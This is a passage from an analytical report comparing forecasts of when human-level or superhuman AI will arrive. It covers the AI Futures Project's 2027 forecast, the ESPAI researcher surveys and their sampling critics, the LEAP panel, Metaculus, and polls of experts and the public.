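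Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which checked an earlier account by the company, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

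### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

They define SAR as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is a much narrower standard than HLMI, which also covers physical work. The group also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Its members give this a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They expect it to follow soon after SAR because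 automated researchers could rapidly improve the next AI systems.

METR's report was the largest single influence on the revision. Lifland and colleagues estimate from it that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the result is 1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72, which is close to their estimate. Making progress 1.7 times as fast is a bigger change than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers spend part of the time they save waiting for results.

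The group then used several methods to get from this pace to a date:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
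| Extend employees' own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson in which software improvements alone keep accelerating progress | 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full simulation that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

The methods give fairly similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so an error in either would affect several dates. The productivity method uses the kind of self-reports that METR gave little weight to, and it produces the latest date in the table.

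The February 2027 date needs particular care because it comes from a few simulated futures that the group's model had considered unlikely. The full model simulates many futures with different assumptions about how research works. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, based on Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The new forecast uses only the futures that match that acceleration. This is reasonable if the world is following one of those unlikely paths. But the model may have given the acceleration such a low probability because the model itself is wrong, in which case the remaining futures are a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways it might be wrong and reach no firm conclusion. When they also require the simulated acceleration to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026,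 the predicted date gets later.

The revision was large. Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Observer reported that earlier in 2026 the group had pushed its expected date for AGI back to 2029–2032. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. On the new estimate, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, so both could be right.

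Others who accept METR's findings are less sure about the year. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research, and thinks this could soon produce agents better than the best humans at almost everything.

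The condition about a slowdown matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities. If companies agreed to do so and SAR arrived in 2029, a forecast of SAR in 2027 would not have failed.

### Dates from laboratory leaders

Before METR's report, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about spring 2030, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They did not give a shared definition of AGI, so they may have meant different things.

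More recent dates are for particular kinds of work. At Davos in January 2026, according to Observer, Amodei said the industry was six to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, which would be between July 2026 and January 2027. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

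Laboratory leaders can see unreleased models and internal data that outside forecasters can't. They also run companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its report. METR's access lends some independent support to the leaders' claims about the present pace of research, but it doesn't test their dates. OpenAI's date is a target for its own work, and the company could miss it even if AI progress elsewhere went as fast as it expects.

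## What surveys of AI researchers have predicted

The AI Futures Project is a small group, and the laboratory leaders who expect AGI within a few years run companies that are trying to build it. Other teams have polled a much wider group, at first dozens of AI researchers and later thousands. These researchers typically give later dates than the laboratory leaders do, though they have moved their dates much earlier since 2022.

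### The first polls

In 1972, Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI in Britain, ran one of the earliest polls. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Nearly all expected it to take at least 20 years, and many said 50 or more.

In 2009, Seth Baum and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI, many of whom expected human-level AI within a few decades. But attendees of such a conference usually believe AGI is possible, and 21 people are too few to represent the whole field.

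Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a larger poll from 2012 and 2013. They sent a short questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The groups' median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 2040, among the AGI conference attendees, to 2050, among the most-cited authors. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that.

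Conference-goers supplied 115 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 replies and the most-cited authors only 29, so enthusiasts probably still had too much weight in the total. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The ESPAI definition is much stricter, so the dates from the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

### How AI Impacts chooses and questions researchers

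Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, avoided the problem with conference audiences by surveying published authors. In 2016 and 2022 she and her colleagues invited people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. They write to every author whose contact details they can find, whether a doctoral student with one paper or the head of a laboratory.

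In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace describes how the team tries to get a broad range of people to answer. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50. They also had test respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how people interpreted each question.

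AI Impacts puts most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents. This lets it cover many topics in about 15 minutes per person and still get an unbiased sample of the respondents for each one. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that in 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL).

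Respondents also see the questions about dates in one of two framings, assigned at random. Half get the fixed-years framing, which names future years and asks how likely the milestone is by then, and half get the fixed-probabilities framing, which names probabilities and asks for the years. The fixed-years framing produces later dates, so AI Impacts combines the results from both. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so one survey can be compared with the next.

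AI Impacts turns the answers into a date in four steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60.
2. The researchers fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs.
3. They average everyone's curves, year by year, to get the aggregate forecast.
4. They read off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

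With n respondents, the third step is:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

If three people give HLMI a 10%, 40% and 85% chance of arriving by 2040, the aggregate forecast for 2040 is their mean, 45%. The date at which the aggregate reaches 50% can therefore differ from the middle respondent's 50% date. A gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

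### The dates from four surveys

The respondent counts in this table come from AI Impacts. The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues' paper, and those for the fourth from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results.

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL | Years away |
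| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Some accounts give 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey, including Portfolio's and the first write-up, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* Both dates refer to the same forecast of about 37 years. Counting from mid-2022 gives mid-2059, so the difference is probably due to rounding.

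Portfolio points out that the predicted wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight of those 27 years are just the passage of time, because an unchanged forecast would also have come eight years closer. The other 19 reflect a change of opinion, nearly all of it after the summer of 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the arrival of large language models, the expected date moved only one year earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, and another five in the 14 months after that.

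ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and governments began to discuss regulating AI. AI Impacts also changed whom it invited, which might have produced the drop by itself, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. They also tested whether the drop could be due to chance by comparing averages after removing extreme answers. Among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 10,000 surveys (p = .0001).

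The dates for FAOL have been less steady. They moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. They have always been decades later than the dates for HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why, though differences in how the two questions are posed may contribute. Quoting only the 2042 date for HLMI leaves out the later FAOL date, which comes from a nearly identical question in the same survey.

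AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The announcement calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had answered the previous one. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also dates the answers to December 2024, so they were 21 months old when published.

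When the researchers answered, o1 was the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of them had seen GPT-5 or a model that could complete half of a set of 12-hour software tasks, and METR had not yet published its first time-horizon chart. They gave the 2042 date before most of the evidence that now persuades people of short timelines existed. They might well give an earlier date today, as they did in 2023 after a year of rapid progress, but AI Impacts has published no later survey that would show whether they would.

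### How far researchers disagree

A single date doesn't show how widely the 2023 survey's forecast is spread. The aggregate chance of HLMI was 10% by 2027, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110 on the same curve. The middle 60% of the probability therefore covers 79 years. On this forecast, HLMI could plausibly arrive in the early 2030s, or not within the lifetimes of people born in 2023.

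The curve is this wide both because individual researchers are unsure and because they disagree with one another, and the average doesn't show how much each contributes. A hundred equally unsure people could produce the same average as a hundred people who were each certain of a different year. Grace and colleagues therefore plotted a random selection of individual forecasts beside the average, and these differed widely in both 2022 and 2023. The confidence interval around the average was narrower in 2023, but only because more people had answered, not because researchers agreed more.

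In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. The two groups read much the same papers and publish at the same conferences, so the difference is hard to attribute to technical knowledge.

AI Impacts also estimated the date indirectly, by asking each researcher how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, then assuming that progress would continue at the same pace. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, it would need another 20. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, somewhat less than the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI when asked directly and far less than the 93 years for FAOL. Allowing for acceleration would shorten the projection further, since 60% of respondents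 said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it and only 17% said it had progressed faster in the first half. But a projection for one area, such as machine translation, is little guide to the areas that will take longest, and HLMI requires human-level performance in all of them.

The researchers were much less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress would accelerate dramatically once AI could do research. AI Impacts described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly right. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. These answers have barely changed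 since 2016, even though the predicted date for HLMI has moved.

### Forecasts for 39 tasks

AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks. It counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in under a year, build a system to do it, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. Each respondent considered four tasks, and each task received around 250 forecasts.

In 2023, researchers gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. These included:

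- building a payment-processing website from scratch
- writing a new song that listeners couldn't tell from a real one by a star such as Taylor Swift
- fine-tuning an open-source language model without human help
- beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play
- folding laundry

They gave the first and third of these at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028. The tasks they placed furthest in the future included wiring a house, proving publishable theorems and solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. The dates for some of these forecasts have already passed.

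The task forecasts moved far less than the forecast for HLMI. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the tasks in both 2022 and 2023. Researchers gave earlier dates for 21 of them and later dates for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier, while the HLMI date moved by 13 years. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' expectations of how quickly AI would master the last and hardest tasks much more than their expectations for the next decade. It is also easier to move a distant date by 13 years than one that was only eight years away.

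Researchers in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in both years, even though they gave an earlier date for HLMI. Part of the shift to later dates was unavoidable because AI Impacts asks for a date in the future, so a task that researchers in 2016 had expected by 2020 could only get a later date in 2023. AI Impacts also kept all the old tasks on the list, including any that AI might already have achieved. The comparison does show that some tasks took longer than researchers had expected, or at least that respondents didn't think anyone had done them yet.

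Before answering about FAOL, the 774 respondents gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but only the date for AI researcher was earlier than in 2016. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast for 2027 on that occupation.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey. For 2024, Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The 2042 date is therefore based on answers from at most 8% of the people the team wrote to.

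These rates are normal for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The results could still be biased if the people who answered expect HLMI sooner or later than those who didn't.

In 2023, AI Impacts looked up basic details of a large number of non-respondents to compare them with respondents. Most groups had answered at similar rates, with two main exceptions. Women answered at about 66% of the overall rate, so they made up about 10% of the researchers on the list but only about 7% of the sample, a difference too small to move an average much. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate. They expect HLMI sooner, so a sample that included them in proportion to their numbers would give a slightly earlier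 date.

The shortage of staff from the leading AI companies probably matters more. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks they are under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the venues it uses to compile its invitation list. Researchers who work full-time on an unreleased model and publish nothing never get an invitation, even though they are the people who have seen the newest systems.

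For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI progress could become explosive. If the same division exists across the field, adding more company staff to ESPAI would make its HLMI date earlier. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate by how much. People who expect AGI soon may also be more likely to join such companies, so company researchers' earlier dates need not come from better information.

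Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may also over-represent people optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thinks AI has little future is unlikely to spend a career on it. Better sampling of AI researchers wouldn't correct this bias, because the doubters would have to come from outside the field.

### The critics and Katja Grace's replies

The best-known complaints about ESPAI concern its questions on human extinction rather than its predicted dates. In 2023, half of the respondents saw at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He objected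 that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist.

If many researchers did as Dietterich did, the remaining sample would lean towards people who take advanced AI seriously, which would also affect the dates they predict. Grace replies that most people couldn't have known what the survey contained when they decided whether to open it. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, but they can see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up only on the third. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

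Grace accepts that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the number of specialists. Among people who had thought about the subject only a little or hardly at all, the median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is strong evidence against the claim that worried activists produced the figure. It is weaker evidence against bias in the predicted dates, because a person can expect HLMI very soon without having thought much about its social effects.

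Her reply about people who refuse on principle is more open to doubt. She knows of a few cases, and a "tiny informal poll" suggested that opinions might explain about 10% of refusals. She thinks even that share is unlikely and that the effect would be small.

The survey's own curve gives a way to check. Suppose that 85 of every 100 invited researchers don't answer, and that 10% of those 85 refuse because they think HLMI is impossible. That makes 8.5 people with a zero chance at every date. If the other 91.5 hold the same views as the respondents, the forecast for the whole list is:

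F_all(t) = 0.915 × F(t)

If 10% of refusals came from people who think HLMI is impossible, the adjusted forecast reaches 50% when the respondents' curve reaches 54.6%. The respondents' curve climbs from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110, and it climbs fastest at the start, so it should pass 54.6% within about ten years of 2047. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, so a delay of at most ten years supports Grace's view that such refusals don't overturn the result. But if the share were 30%, the respondents' curve would have to reach 67%, and the delay could be as long as 36 years. A tiny informal poll isn't enough to rule out a share that high.

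Other critics object that nobody has a sound technical basis for such predictions, however well the survey is run. Grace largely agrees, saying there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommending that readers treat them as rough estimates. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting. Grace still defends asking researchers because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

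### Newer polls

A much smaller poll in October 2026 produced far more dramatic numbers. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, they answered as follows when asked about the arrival of AGI:

| Answer | Share | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It already exists | 22.3% | 22.3% |
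| Within two years | 24.3% | 46.6% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 66.0% |
| Nobody can build it | 3.9% | – |

The median answer therefore falls in the three-to-five-year band, between 2029 and 2031, more than ten years before ESPAI's date for HLMI. Much of that difference must come from the definitions, since Cybernews set a much easier standard for AGI than ESPAI did for HLMI. It described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained for. The poll also came 22 months after the latest ESPAI, in an autumn when OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

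The poll is weaker evidence than ESPAI, even on the question it asked. The 22.3% who think AGI exists are 23 of the 103 respondents. Even if the sample were random, the true share could easily lie between 14% and 30%, and there are too few respondents to compare regions or to separate company staff from academics. Cybernews also accepted people who had contributed only to preprints, which authors post without outside review. ESPAI's respondents all had papers at one of six selective venues, and AI Impacts knows which people on its list didn't reply.

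Some researchers in the poll think AGI needs a technological breakthrough but don't expect a long wait. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than half of the researchers think a breakthrough is needed, and Playtech puts the share at 52.4%. Since 66% think AGI exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% must hold both views. They either expect the breakthrough very soon or think it has already happened.

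A larger survey, with more than 4,000 respondents, dealt mainly with researchers' attitudes to AI and offers no alternative to the ESPAI dates. When researchers were asked to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named a threat to human existence, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with ESPAI's results, because someone can give extinction a 5% or 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation or jobs. The survey had about 50% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at only 4%, so an even larger share of the researchers contacted did not respond.

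## What forecasting panels and the public predict

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at selected venues, so each of its surveys reaches a different group. The predicted date may change between surveys because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered. A panel removes much of this uncertainty by questioning the same people repeatedly.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does this for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge predictions, started it in summer 2025 as a three-year series of monthly surveys. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the panel has over 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry.

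For comparison, FRI puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site. Many of the members of the public were especially engaged participants in earlier studies. FRI weights the public's answers to match the US population, but weighting by characteristics such as age can't fully correct for a sample of people who enjoy answering long surveys.

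The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave of questions, from April and May 2026. This wave repeated a question from the first about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the same people gave higher forecasts on average the second time. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, as 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

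### How LEAP settles a question about AGI

Some LEAP questions will have answers that anyone can look up, such as the highest score on a named benchmark. But nobody has the authority to announce that AGI exists, so FRI asks its panelists to predict what the panel itself will conclude. This gives the question a definite answer, but panelists are then forecasting their colleagues' opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 might give a later date because she thinks the others will take years to admit it.

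Such answers are easy to misreport. One question in LEAP's first report asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress (slow, moderate or rapid) at the end of 2030. FRI at first presented the average percentages as the probabilities of the three outcomes, and the post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected. If every panelist is certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer is 20%, but every panelist thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. FRI later changed the wording of its report.

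One reasonable argument for asking about other people's opinions is that a researcher may be embarrassed to say that AI will overtake her own profession but willing to predict that her colleagues will say so. However, readers must then keep track of whose opinion each number describes.

### LEAP's dates for AGI

The AGI question in the eighth wave does ask for a probability. FRI asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and then in what year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

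- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The first condition is very demanding because of the word "every". A system that beat the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it couldn't match architects. But the definition is less demanding than HLMI in that it excludes physical work and allows the system to be expensive.

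The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Press reports will usually quote the years alone, but the years assume that the panel does reach agreement this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast for the experts:

| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
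| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance in the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 values, so a straight line between them gives a date of about 2057. A reader who takes "2050" to mean an even chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about seven years too early. This is only an approximation, since the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median year are probably different people.

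These dates are later than 2042, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in the latest ESPAI, even though HLMI also covers physical work. The only difference in definition that could easily explain this is LEAP's comparison with top professionals. The dates may also be later because LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, and because its panelists have to allow for the time a majority might take to agree. FRI's description of the milestone is also somewhat confusing, because a footnote describes it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

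FRI's report documents only the panel's change on the ten-level scale. Its title suggests that the panel changed its AGI dates, but the report gives no earlier answers to the AGI question, so readers can't tell how far those dates moved.

The experts were also far from unanimous about AI's future in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found in its first results that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. The great majority of forecasts were much more conservative than laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

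### An odd slowdown in the panel's forecasts

FRI also asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. All three groups expected it to roughly double by the end of the year, but they gave widely different years for the first model to reach eight hours. The last column below shows the doubling time these answers imply after 2026, assuming the model arrives in the middle of the stated year.

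| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | about 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | about 7 years |

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling every seven months, METR's original estimate of the trend. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.23 doublings, which at the same pace would happen in September 2027, while the experts' median forecast is 2030.

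The panelists may expect progress to slow sharply in 2027. They may also doubt that METR will have enough long tasks to confirm an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. Or they may have answered the two questions separately, without anyone checking that the answers were consistent. The public's answers suggest something like this, because they imply that the horizon will double in eight months and then take seven years to double again, which is hard to explain. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, already close to what the panel expected for December.

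### Metaculus and its two versions of AGI

Metaculus, a forecasting website, keeps a running forecast to which anyone can add a prediction and change it at any time. Its two best-known AGI questions specify tests that a single AI system must pass, so nobody has to decide whether the system matches people in general.

The easier question concerns "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a system must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score at least 90% on interpreting ambiguous pronouns in a set of sentences. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

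The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, score highly on academic questions across many subjects, and reach 90% accuracy on programming problems like those in job interviews. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from the car's instructions.

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed median forecasts of 23 August 2028 for the easier milestone (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the harder one (about 1,900). People could quote either date as "Metaculus's AGI forecast", though the two are about four years apart.

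Sarma and colleagues note that, over a longer period, forecasts for Metaculus's thresholds moved from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. Five years from 2025 is about 2030, so by July 2026 the forecast date for the harder milestone seems to have moved roughly two years later. The size of this shift is uncertain because the 2025 figure is a round number in a footnote, but Metaculus forecasts do appear to have moved later while AI systems improved rapidly.

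One reason could be the nature of the tests. School mathematics is no longer much of an obstacle for systems that get perfect scores under olympiad grading. But someone still has to run all the tests on one system, and a laboratory gains little by teaching its best model to play a 1984 video game or build a model car. The forecast dates therefore include some guess about when someone will choose to do this.

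Both Metaculus dates are much earlier than LEAP's 2050, but neither question requires a machine to outperform leading professionals in every office job. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, and people who spend their free time predicting AGI may be more likely than most to expect it soon.

### Three scenarios for 2030

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI specialists came from AI companies and from think tanks that work on AI policy. The researchers gave every respondent the same descriptions of AI in 2030, which makes the groups easier to compare.

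Each person divided 100% among three scenarios according to which one a panel of experts would judge the best match for AI's abilities at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI works as a collaborator. It can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
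- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do in days research that would take people years, write a prize-quality book and negotiate the contract for it.

Karger and colleagues counted an ability only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the technology.

The groups' average forecasts were very similar. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the combined chance each group assigned to moderate or rapid progress. The final column, from the full paper, shows how widely the members of each group disagreed about the slow scenario.

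| Group | People | Moderate or rapid | Slow | Middle half of answers for slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 39% | 17–60% |
| AI specialists | 52 | 62% | 38% | 17–60% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 45% | 30–66% |
| Public | 401 | 59% | 41% | 20–60% |

The groups' averages differ by at most seven points, but among AI specialists, a quarter gave the slow scenario 17% or less and another quarter gave it at least 60%. Whether someone works in AI is therefore a very weak predictor of which scenario they expect.

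Only the rapid scenario resembles the claim that machines will soon match people. Economists gave it 14.0% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. These are probabilities that the rapid scenario will be the closest of the three to what happens, which isn't quite the same as AI surpassing people at most tasks by 2030. If AI ended up well beyond the moderate description but short of the rapid one, a panel might reasonably choose "rapid". No scenario has less progress than "slow", so someone who expects AI to stall has to choose "slow".

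Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Karger and colleagues paid the experts $100 an hour, which should encourage careful answers but probably put off busy people. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (about 3%) finished. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those on the invitation list. Reweighting the economists by experience and region had little effect on the results, but there were too few AI specialists to reweight their answers in the same way.

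When asked to assume that the rapid scenario had come true, the economists still expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now, and attributed only about half of the fall to AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

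### What the public expects

Americans were predicting early dates before chatbots became popular. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would outperform the median person at almost every economically relevant task. AI researchers in the 2016 ESPAI had predicted that a stricter milestone would be reached in 2061.

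The Sentience Institute, a US research group, asks Americans about sentient AI in its AI, Morality and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years, and one in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient. A machine could be sentient without performing at a human level, and vice versa, so these answers are not forecasts of human-level performance. They do suggest that many people expected very humanlike machines soon.

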